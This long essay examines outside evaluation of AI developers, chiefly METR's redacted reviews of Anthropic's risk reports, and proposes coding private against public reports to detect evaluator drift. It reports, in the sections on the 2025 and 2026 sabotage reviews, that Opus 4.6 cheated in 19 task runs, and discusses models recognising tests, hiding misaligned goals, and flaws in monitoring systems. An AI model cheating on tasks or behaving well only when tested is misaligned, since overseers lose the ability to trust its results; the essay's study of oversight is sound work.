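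The loss is clearest on bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR found none that it considered significant for the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, a decision Zvi regretted. As a result, outside specialists, such as experts in computer chips, cannot check it for errors that METR's staff may have missed.

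McCandlish stressed that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the assessment, but can require only narrowly defined redactions from the embedded team. The November redactions are therefore weak evidence of how the October agreement will work. Even a narrower right might not have kept much of this evidence public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and METR's assessment drew heavily on such details. Whether METR's embedded team can publish them depends on how the agreement defines its redaction categories.

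### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR has for some time published redaction statements like the one at the top of the November assessment. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the developer removed anything and whether the removal affected the conclusions. The statement places little burden on the developer, because it need not reveal any of the withheld facts.

How much readers learn from a redaction notice depends on its wording. Suppose a report has 10 favourable and 4 unfavourable findings left after redaction, so 71% are favourable. If the evaluator says only that the developer made redactions, readers cannot tell how far that share is from the original. If the evaluator says that the developer removed 6 findings, readers can work out that the original share was between 50% (all 6 were unfavourable) and 80% (all 6 were favourable). If the evaluator adds that 4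 of the 6 were unfavourable, readers can work out that the original share was 60% without learning what any of the removed findings were.

METR's statements have varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next:

- After METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in reply to a reader. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions.
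- In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR went further and gave a verdict. It found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance by the reasons that Anthropic had given publicly, and found that the public version marked them accurately.
- In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the statement was that no company had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.
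- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR promised that the text described every redaction that had been important to its conclusions.

The evaluator's judgment of whether the redactions were justified is the most useful of these, because the evaluator has seen the hidden material and readers haven't. A statement that the redactions did not affect the conclusions means only that the evaluator would have concluded the same without the missing material. A reader might weigh that material differently. For example, someone who doubted METR's interpretation of GPT-5's reasoning would have wanted the longer extracts.

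A developer can also avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. METR reviewed the section on automated research and found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but said it had not reviewed whether excluding the underlying evidence was appropriate. A reader who looked only for redactions would have thought the report fully open, although it withheld the same kind of material as a heavily redacted report.

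Redactions appear to have grown, from minor ones in 2025 to the removal of most of the best evidence in November 2026, but this does not prove that Anthropic has become more secretive. METR said that its access to internal data for the November assessment was unprecedented. An evaluator that sees only a public model has almost nothing for the developer to redact, whereas one that sees training data, computing budgets and forecasts for future models has a great deal. Counting redactions alone would therefore make the shallowest evaluation look the most transparent. It is fairer to compare what readers could learn from the redacted report with what they could have learned without the evaluation, and the November assessment does well by that measure.

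### Conclusions without the evidence

The November assessment is a large example of what Buck calls evidence-laundering, because its conclusions rely on facts it does not state. An evaluator launders evidence if she writes that, based on private facts, things look fine, but not if she reports that a model completed 14 of 40 tasks, even though readers have to trust her count. The alternative is to base the analysis only on what the audience already knows or has clearance to see, which would have ruled out most of METR's work at Anthropic.

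Evaluators sometimes withhold their own evidence while the developer has nothing to hide, as in the tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and UK AISI in Buck's table of projects. One likely reason for withholding test questions is that developers could train their models on them. This secrecy protects the test from the developer, so it raises less suspicion of capture, but outsiders are no better able to check the result.

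A conclusion published without its evidence can still inform readers if they know roughly how reliable the evaluator is on that kind of question. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's claim is true, and an evaluator with access to the private evidence confirms it. If the evaluator gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the reader's confidence should rise to 79% (0.27/0.34). If the evaluator is right only 65% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to 44%.

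On a narrow question with a clear answer, such as whether an agent contacted an outside server in March, a competent evaluator with full logs might well reach 90% confidence. Her conclusion then gives readers most of what they need, and publishing the logs would add little except server names. Readers can also do without the technical details of security holes. When a METR staff member found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems, readers needed to know that they existed and whether Anthropic had fixed them, but publishing instructions for exploiting them would have done harm.

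The evidence on how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI is ambiguous, experts disagree about it, and there are no past answers to check against the truth, so nobody can say whether METR is right 90% or 65% of the time on such questions. Readers can still learn something from METR's conclusion, since the data changed the minds of its own staff. But the case for publishing the evidence is strongest on questions like this one.

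Secrecy also makes it harder to compare companies. Buck thinks a developer has less reason to share private information if the evaluator will use it to rank the developer against competitors. METR deliberately made such comparisons very hard in its Frontier Risk Report, and didn't say which company some of the information came from. That may have helped persuade four competitors to take part. But a reader worried about a practice in the report might not be able to tell whether Meta or Google was responsible, so neither company would face much public pressure to stop.

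## How comparing public and private reports can reveal drift

In November, METR compared two versions of Anthropic's risk report. Nobody appears to have compared an AI evaluator's own private and public reports over several years. Such a comparison could show whether the public reports are becoming milder than what the evaluator thinks. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons between two accounts of the same drug trials.

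### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must first tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it will rely on and how it will measure success. FDA statisticians then check the results against the raw data. But doctors rely on published reports, and journals can print only what somebody submits. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews with the published reports for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004.

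The researchers had FDA reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients. To find the article on each trial, they matched the drug, doses, number of patients, duration and lead investigator. If they found no article, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. The table shows what happened to the trials.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
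|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo, using a standard scale on which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With the FDA's figures, the average was 0.31 for all trials and 0.37 for published trials alone. With the journals' figures, it was 0.41. So of the 0.10 increase, roughly 0.06 came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from how the articles reported the rest. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance. Nine articles omitted that result and two placed it below a more favorable one.

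The study has limits that would also apply to AI reports. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers, companies or journal editors were responsible for the missing articles. They left out articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. They also used the FDA's judgment as the standard, so the comparison would not have revealed it if the FDA's own reviewers had become too lenient.

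In AI, the equivalent of an unpublished trial is an evaluation that ends without a report. In its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR let participants leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Turner and colleagues could count unpublished trials because companies had to register them. A comparison of evaluators' reports would likewise need a register that lists each evaluation when it begins.

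### Coding the reports

The method below is an illustration, not an established test. Coders apply it to one engagement (a single piece of work by an evaluator for a developer), then repeat it for later engagements.

1. Collect the evaluator's private report, its public report and the developer's own public account of the same model and period.
2. Divide each document into findings and match them. A finding is a single claim about a capability, a safeguard or the developer's conduct. Coders can match findings by model version, test, number of runs and date, much as Turner and colleagues used doses and patient numbers.
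3. Hide where each passage comes from by removing names and house style, and mix passages from all years in random order. Coders who worked through the reports year by year might become more lenient themselves, which would look like drift in the evaluator.
4. Have two coders independently rate the severity of each finding from 0 to 4.
5. Record omitted findings, added hedges such as "may" or "in some cases", changes in the cause given for a problem, and wording that first appeared in the developer's documents.
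6. Check how often the coders agree before they discuss their differences.
7. Repeat the process for each engagement, with the same instructions.

On the severity scale, 0 could mean that the evaluator found no problem, and 1 that it found a flaw that doesn't affect the developer's safety claims. A score of 2 would mean a weakness that other safeguards cover, 3 a weakness that makes a safety claim doubtful, and 4 a danger serious enough to stop a release. In the earlier example of the agent that tried to send out passwords, a coder might give 2 to "existing safeguards contained every attempt" and 3 to "only the last of three safeguards stopped them".

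Suppose the two coders give the same score to 75 findings out of 100. Some of that agreement is luck, because most findings may be 2s and 3s. If they would agree on 30 by luck, they have agreed on 45 of the other 70, or 64%, a measure called Cohen's kappa. If the figure is much lower, the instructions are probably too vague, and small differences between reports mean little.

The coders must also decide how to score a finding that is missing from the public report. Suppose a private report has five findings with severity scores of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3.0. The public report omits the worst finding and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining four average 2.75, so the public report looks almost as severe. If the missing finding counts as 0, because readers learned nothing of it, the average drops to 2.2. The second figure is closer to what readers lost, but a researcher should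 report both, as Turner and colleagues did with missing trials and rewritten ones.

The comparison also depends on which draft counts as the private report. During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, both organizations revised their texts several times as they exchanged evidence. METR's first draft would show its opinion before Anthropic had commented, but it may also contain mistakes that Anthropic rightly corrected. Coding the first draft, the final private version and the public version would show when the wording changed.

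### Two public reports that look alike

Let *p* be the average severity in the evaluator's private report, *q* the average in its public report and *d* the average in the developer's public account. Then:

*p* − *d* = (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *d*)

The left side is the private distance, which is how much more severe the evaluator's private opinion is than the developer's account. The first term on the right is the publication gap, and the second is the public distance, the only part outsiders can measure. The equation is always true, so it proves nothing by itself, but it shows where a change came from. The table gives invented scores for a first report and for two ways the relationship might look three years later.

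| | *p* | *q* | *d* | Private distance (*p* − *d*) | Publication gap (*p* − *q*) | Public distance (*q* − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Later, case A | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Later, case B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The public distance has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2 in case A and to 0.1 in case B. An outsider would see an evaluator that has moved most of the way to the developer's account, and could hardly tell the two cases apart.

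The private reports distinguish the two cases. In case A, the evaluator is as worried as it was at the start but tells the public less, so the publication gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.8. Something softened its reports before publication, whether the evaluator's own caution, the developer's comments or redaction. In case B, the gap is still 0.2 because the evaluator's private opinion has changed as much as its public one.

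A small gap between an evaluator's private and public reports is no cause for alarm. METR has acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. That can be good practice, since a public accusation needs stronger evidence than a private question. A growing gap is harder to explain this way unless the evaluator's evidence has been getting weaker.

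The public distance can also shrink because the developer revises its account. If the developer reads a critical draft and makes its own account more severe, *d* might rise from 2.0 to 2.7 while *p* and *q* stay the same. The public distance is then 0.1, as in case B, but here the cause is that the evaluator persuaded the developer. Developers do revise their accounts during a review. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public text roughly as the update anticipated. Coders should therefore take *d* from the version written before the evaluator commented, and score the revised version separately.

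In March, METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Each pair comes with an appendix on how the versions differ, so researchers could practise the coding on them now. But all four documents are public, so comparing them cannot reveal a publication gap.

### What would expose sincere capture

Case B could reflect a safer model, the correction of an early mistake, or unjustified leniency, and comparing reports cannot show which. This is a serious weakness if evaluators, like the advisers in the experiments, believe their own slanted judgments.

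One remedy is to ask people who have never worked with the developer to score the evidence behind the first and third reports without seeing either report. The evaluator's own scores were 3.0 and 2.3.

| Newcomers' score for the first report's evidence | Newcomers' score for the third report's evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.3 | The model or its safeguards improved |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | The evaluator's first report was too severe |
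| 3.0 | 3.0 | The evaluator became more lenient |

This works only if the evaluator kept its evidence. METR received some information verbally during the 2025 review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a draft of an internal review. Newcomers who had only the developer's documents would be judging different evidence than the original evaluator did. They would also know less about the developer's systems, so they might overlook a problem or mistake a harmless log for an alarming one.

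A bigger difficulty is that the evaluator chose what to collect. If it stopped asking for the logs most likely to contain bad news, its file would look reassuring to anyone. A second evaluator that can request evidence directly from the developer would avoid this problem. Suppose the second evaluator scores the model 2.9 in the third year, when the first scores it 2.3. The second may simply be stricter, so the gap alone does not show which is right. If both had scored the model 3.0 in the first year, a difference in strictness could not explain the later gap. The second evaluator therefore needs to score the model from the start, or at least score the old evidence too.

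Later incidents can settle some disagreements between reports without relying on anyone's judgment. Suppose the milder report implies a 5% chance of a serious incident each year and the harsher one implies 20%. The chance of a year without an incident is 95% if the milder report is right and 80% if the harsher one is. Over three years, the chances of no incident are 86% and 51%, so three years without one would favour the milder report by a factor of about 1.7. A single incident in the first year would favour the harsher report by a factor of 4. A mild report therefore gains support slowly but can lose it quickly after an incident, provided that someone detects and discloses the incident. Incident records provide the least evidence about the rarest and worst dangers, where everyone hopes there will be no incidents.

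### Other reasons for the scores to change

Models and safeguards change between reports, and the list of findings changes with them. Suppose the first report has five findings with an average score of 3.0. The third repeats all five in the same words and adds five minor ones, each scored 1. The average falls to 2.0, even though the evaluator has softened nothing and has told readers more. Coders should therefore track recurring findings separately and report the highest score as well as the average, because one finding of 4 may matter more than everything else in the report.

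There are also very few reports. Suppose each report has 10 findings, and the drop in severity from the private version to the public one has a standard deviation of 0.8 across findings. The standard error of each report's publication gap is then 0.8/√10, or about 0.25, and the standard error of the change in the gap between two reports is about 0.36. The 0.6 growth in the gap in case A would be only 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 40 findings in each report, it would be 3.4 standard errors and much more convincing.

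Even that calculation is optimistic, because the findings in one report are not independent. The same people wrote them under the same contract, so one difficult negotiation could soften all 40. Turner and colleagues could compare 12 drugs, and every drug had a larger effect in the journals than in the FDA's files. Three reports by one evaluator on one developer give researchers only two changes to examine. With so little material, researchers could also find a trend by chance if they tried enough measures, so they should choose their main measure before reading the reports, as drug companies must before a trial.

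Lawful redaction, such as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment, can account for a large part of the gap. Coders can separate it from other editing by scoring a third text, the private report with only the permitted redactions applied. If this text's average score is *r*, the publication gap is (*p* − *r*) + (*r* − *q*), where the first term is the effect of redaction and the second that of other editing. If *r* is 2.3 in case A, redaction accounts for 0.7 of the gap and other editing for 0.1. The evaluator would have softened almost nothing itself, although its readers would be just as badly informed. If *r* is 2.9, redaction explains very little of the gap, and the evaluator or the developer has rewritten the findings.

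The hardest problem is that people write differently when they expect an inspection. An evaluator that expected this comparison could narrow the gap by making its private report milder. Suppose its staff would score the danger at 3.0 but write a private report that scores 2.4 and a public one that scores 2.2. The numbers would resemble case B, and the developer would also lose a frank warning. Or the evaluator could fill its private report with dire warnings to protect itself in case something went wrong, which would create a gap even if it hadn't softened the public report. Developers might also prefer mild private reports, because a court could later read them.

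Private reports are already written for a reader with a stake in them. METR, for example, prepared one for each of the four developers in its pilot. Staff notes written before any meeting with the developer would be closer to what the evaluators think, but people will soon stop writing frank notes if they expect outsiders to read them. As a compromise, each evaluator could record a severity score for each finding, without explanation, before the team starts drafting. Scores are quicker to give than paragraphs and harder to polish, and they would preserve disagreements within the team that a single report tends to hide.

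### Copied text in the glyphosate assessment

Borrowed wording is the only item on the coding list that software can measure directly. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which had assessed glyphosate's health risks for the European Union, disagreed. After reports that BfR had copied from the manufacturers, nine members of the European Parliament commissioned a comparison of BfR's text with the manufacturers' text. *Researchers accuse German authority of plagiarism in glyphosate review* (Grobe, 2019) reports that EU regulators had based their decision to relicense glyphosate on BfR's assessment.

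Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, used the program WCopyfind to find passages that matched the application from the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of manufacturers that included Monsanto. They then read each match and classed it as plagiarism if BfR had presented the manufacturers' words as its own. They did the same for chapters by the German Environment Agency, which had assessed published studies on environmental risks.

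| Part of the assessment | Copied text | Of the whole text, plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| BfR on the manufacturers' own studies | 81.4% | 0% |
| BfR on published studies of health risks | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environment Agency on published studies of environmental risks | 2.5% | 0.1% |

BfR copied the most in the chapters on the manufacturers' own studies, but there it had explained that it would reproduce their descriptions and then add comments in italics. In the chapters on published studies, it copied the manufacturers' descriptions and judgments without saying so. Even its account of how it had assessed those studies came largely from the application.

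BfR's report rated the reliability of published studies 58 times, and all 58 ratings matched the manufacturers' in both wording and grade. If an independent reviewer agreed with the manufacturers on 95% of such ratings, the chance of agreeing on all 58 would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. At 99% agreement, the chance would be 56%, so the result is less suspicious if the ratings were easy. BfR added its own comments after the ratings in some chapters, such as the one on cancer, but not in the chapter on DNA damage.

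BfR rejected the accusation. It argued that authorities commonly take over passages from an application after reviewing them critically. It said that other German authorities had followed the same conventions, as had EU countries for more than 450 other pesticide ingredients. Its president, Andreas Hensel, added that the rules for scientific publications did not apply to documents between authorities. The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found unattributed copying in 15 of 25 other pesticide assessments, which suggests that BfR was not unusual. But the Environment Agency's figure shows that an authority could assess published studies with hardly any copying.

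The analysis is not neutral either, since Burtscher-Schaden worked for the environmental group Global 2000 and had already, in a book, accused BfR of copying. Two outside plagiarism experts checked samples of the matches, and the compared documents are public, so others can repeat the work. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden believe the copying changed BfR's conclusion, but matching text cannot show what BfR's scientists would have decided if they had written every page themselves.

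This study measured only the formula's public distance, and it measured wording instead of severity. Turner and colleagues came closer to measuring the private distance, since they compared a regulator's internal judgment with articles on industry-sponsored trials. Neither study measured a publication gap for a single evaluator or followed an evaluator over time.

### What similarity scores and AI coders miss

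The glyphosate figures show that a high similarity score alone does not indicate capture, since the chapters with the most copying were the ones that disclosed it. Council members of COPE, which advises academic journals on publishing ethics, likewise considered the percentage of overlap between two papers meaningless until somebody had examined the text in detail. Many of the matches in that case came from tables of standard measurements. AI reports also share a good deal of standard language, including benchmark names, definitions from safety policies and descriptions of how a test works.

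Similarity scores can be too high or too low. "The monitor caught every attempt in our tests" and "the monitor missed every attempt in our tests" share seven of their eight words but mean the opposite. "Safeguards contained all six attempts" and "nothing got past the company's defences" share no words but give the reader the same reassuring impression. An evaluator that wanted to hide its dependence could do so by paraphrasing.

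The result also depends on which pages the researcher counts. BfR claimed the analysis had found that BfR wrote about 90% of the decisive chapter of its assessment independently. Noichl (2019) and eight other members of the European Parliament replied that the analysis contained no such conclusion. They pointed out that almost half of the section on glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer at the centre of the dispute, was copied. An AI evaluator could write 95% of a report itself and take the summary from the developer. Coders should give separate figures for summaries, conclusions and descriptions of methods, and record who used a phrase first.

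AI models could do much of this coding, which is appealing because there is so much text. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes the August edition of Anthropic's report as 186 pages long and mostly new. A model can recognise a paraphrase that matching software would miss, and it can score every passage with the same instructions. If it rated everything 0.3 points too low, the publication gap would not change, because the error would cancel when the coders subtracted *q* from *p*.

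Other errors would not cancel out. A model that treated hedged sentences as much less serious than plain ones would exaggerate the gap whenever the public version was more hedged. The model might also recognise a published report from its training data, in which case hiding the source of each passage would not work. Two runs of the same model may agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

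Choosing a model is also difficult. A model from the developer under study might favour its maker, and using a competitor's model would mean sending that competitor the developer's confidential documents. Researchers could avoid sending the documents to either company by running an openly available model on their own machines, though it may code the reports less accurately. They could test any model by swapping the developers' names and checking whether the scores change. They could also insert a few sentences whose severity they have deliberately altered. People should still code a random sample of findings, and every finding that determines whether the gap has grown, without seeing the model's scores.

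### Who could hold the private reports

The developer and the evaluator already have the private report, but both have an interest in how the comparison turns out. Either could withhold an embarrassing draft or leave out an engagement that ended badly. Whoever makes the comparison therefore needs a right to see the reports and drafts from every engagement, the ability to keep private material confidential, and the freedom to publish the results without either side's approval.

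A government agency could meet the first two conditions, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes oversight bodies that might take on such a role. Outsiders could also request the agency's records, as colleagues of Turner's team did under the Freedom of Information Act to get many of the FDA reviews the team used. But half of the drugs had been on the market for more than 11 years when the article appeared, and people who read AI evaluators' reports can't wait that long. Developers might also share less with evaluators if the public could request the records. A fixed delay before release, perhaps two or three years, would protect the most valuable technical details while leaving time to correct an evaluator that had started to drift.

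University researchers would have less reason to protect either side, provided the developer did not fund them. They could code the reports in a secure room and leave with only the scores. An attacker or competitor could do nothing with a score such as a publication gap of 0.8. Readers would have to trust the coders much as they now have to trust the evaluator, so it would help if two teams from different institutions coded the same reports and published their scores separately.

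The holder should also receive each private report on the day the evaluator finishes it. At the same time, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The code would not reveal the report's contents, but nobody could later replace a harsh report with a milder one undetected.

METR's four private reports from early 2026 could be a starting point. They would be awkward to code because METR combined its public findings in one report, so some public passages have no single private counterpart. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it publishes a separate public report for each developer then, a researcher with access to the private reports could calculate the gap between each developer's public and private reports.

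## What published reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI show so far

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. That is too few to determine whether METR's framing has drifted, but the reviews are detailed enough for readers to follow a single disagreement from one to the next.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
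|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing |
| 12 March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to questions | Veto; METR reworded one minor point |
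| 8 May 2026 | The risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research is very low | A private supplement to the report, plus material from the March review | Veto; no redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto; no redactions, minor changes of wording |
| 5 November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low, and AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |

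METR wrote in March and again in May that it wanted Anthropic to have the right only to redact, not to veto. Anthropic still had its veto for the review of 20 October, which METR had agreed to before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators.

### Sabotage risk in October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

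In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted part of the argument. A model might learn in training to act on a bad goal without spelling it out in its reasoning, and Anthropic's tests could then miss it. The model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough.

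The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make the reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, it might have unknowingly passed on a mistaken assurance.

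Other checks were more limited. To catch misrepresentations, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen their company's answers. It had completed one such interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant disagreements, and the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that Anthropic addressed some of the original disagreements and that some in the final version are new. Because METR published only the final version, outsiders can't tell how many disagreements were dropped because Anthropic fixed the problem rather than because METR changed its mind. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts of the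 risk report, so METR was partly judging a text its own staff had helped improve.

### Two versions in March 2026

METR was more open about its revisions the next time. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the text Anthropic shared on 11 February, and a second review with the same title covers a revision Anthropic shared on 3 March.

METR agreed again that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its two major objections were that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests for misalignment, and that Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

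Some of METR's doubts came from its own work. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, although it checked the two models differently.

The first version of the review lists 8 significant and 15 minor disagreements, and the second lists 6 and 9. METR describes the changes as "mostly subtractive" and lists every disagreement it removed, so readers can check each one against Anthropic's revised text. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The wording of the overall conclusion did not change.

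The two versions also differ in smaller ways. In the first, METR wrote that the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour gives no strong assurance about the newer one. In the second, it wrote that they "are plausibly significant enough", which makes the criticism milder. But METR also dropped a remark that its own measurements were "very uncertain", which makes the criticism firmer. METR may have added the hedge in response to new information or to Anthropic's revisions, or to protect Anthropic's secrets, which was its reason for rewording one passage on this subject. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, and a single word would hardly matter unless similar hedges kept appearing in later reviews.

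METR (2026) told readers to prefer the review of the February text, the harsher of the two. This precaution keeps the developer's last-minute corrections from hiding how weak its original case was.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that its case depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale. The 2026 report did not list this assumption, and METR objected in both versions of its review. Comparing the new report with the earlier one made METR stricter, whereas the auditors Moore and colleagues describe let their standard slip a little each year.

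### The staff survey and the May 2026 review

Anthropic's February risk report also covered the danger that AI automates research, which could speed up the development of weapons or of more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

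METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey of Anthropic employees. The lowest answer they could choose was a chance of less than 50%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have produced a unanimous "unlikely", which is poor support for a claim that the risk is very low. The survey's title and wording made clear that Anthropic would use it to rule the ability in or out, and one question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied more risk, but apparently did not question those who had given reassuring answers.

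METR had discussed the same survey in March. It called Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated, but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones after Anthropic contacted them. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had apparently taken the error from Anthropic's account, and it came to light only when Anthropic shared more detail. METR's May review reported more accurately that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

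On another point, METR softened its view. In March it was very uncertain whether the follow-up had put pressure on the five. In May it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, because Anthropic had supplied more information. That information consisted of Anthropic's own summaries, so METR had evidence for the change, but it came from the party with a stake in the answer.

METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was very low or that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

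As it did in March, METR published both a harsher original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. The updated version leaves out one significant and one minor disagreement because METR expected Anthropic to correct its own text.

METR also argued that Anthropic had set the wrong test by trying to rule out the full automation of research. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Within six months, this possibility had become the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

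### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. (METR had described the February conclusion on automated research as "very low", although in a passage that METR quoted, Anthropic itself wrote "low".)

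These ratings make drift harder to detect, because Anthropic may have moved closer to METR's view of misalignment risk while METR's view stayed the same.

METR reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal report. They made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments, and changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. Reviewers who see only the internal report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover evidence that Anthropic left out of it.

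For the section on automated research, METR used the private report, internal data and interviews to test Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises that claim. Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

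The factor of two matters because Anthropic has attached promises to it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. This appears to be what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

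In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could agree about the risk and disagree about the threshold because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. If the models had crossed it, the promised precautions were due, even though the low risk alone gave Anthropic no reason to hurry.

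The public version could understate the acceleration, as METR complained, even if every sentence in it were true. "Not yet twice as fast" is true whether research is 1.3 or 1.9 times as fast. A year's worth of progress takes about nine months at the lower speed and just over six at the higher. A government deciding how soon it needs new rules would want to know the actual speed.

The case against Anthropic would be stronger if the public could compare the two versions. For now, readers have only the public text and METR's opinion of how it differs from what METR believed was true. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would explain leaving a figure out, but it is a weaker excuse for wording that leads readers to expect a low figure.

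### What "twice as fast" means

In a separate assessment published the same day as the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate compares Anthropic's progress with its own earlier progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what that research would be without AI, so the two results can differ.

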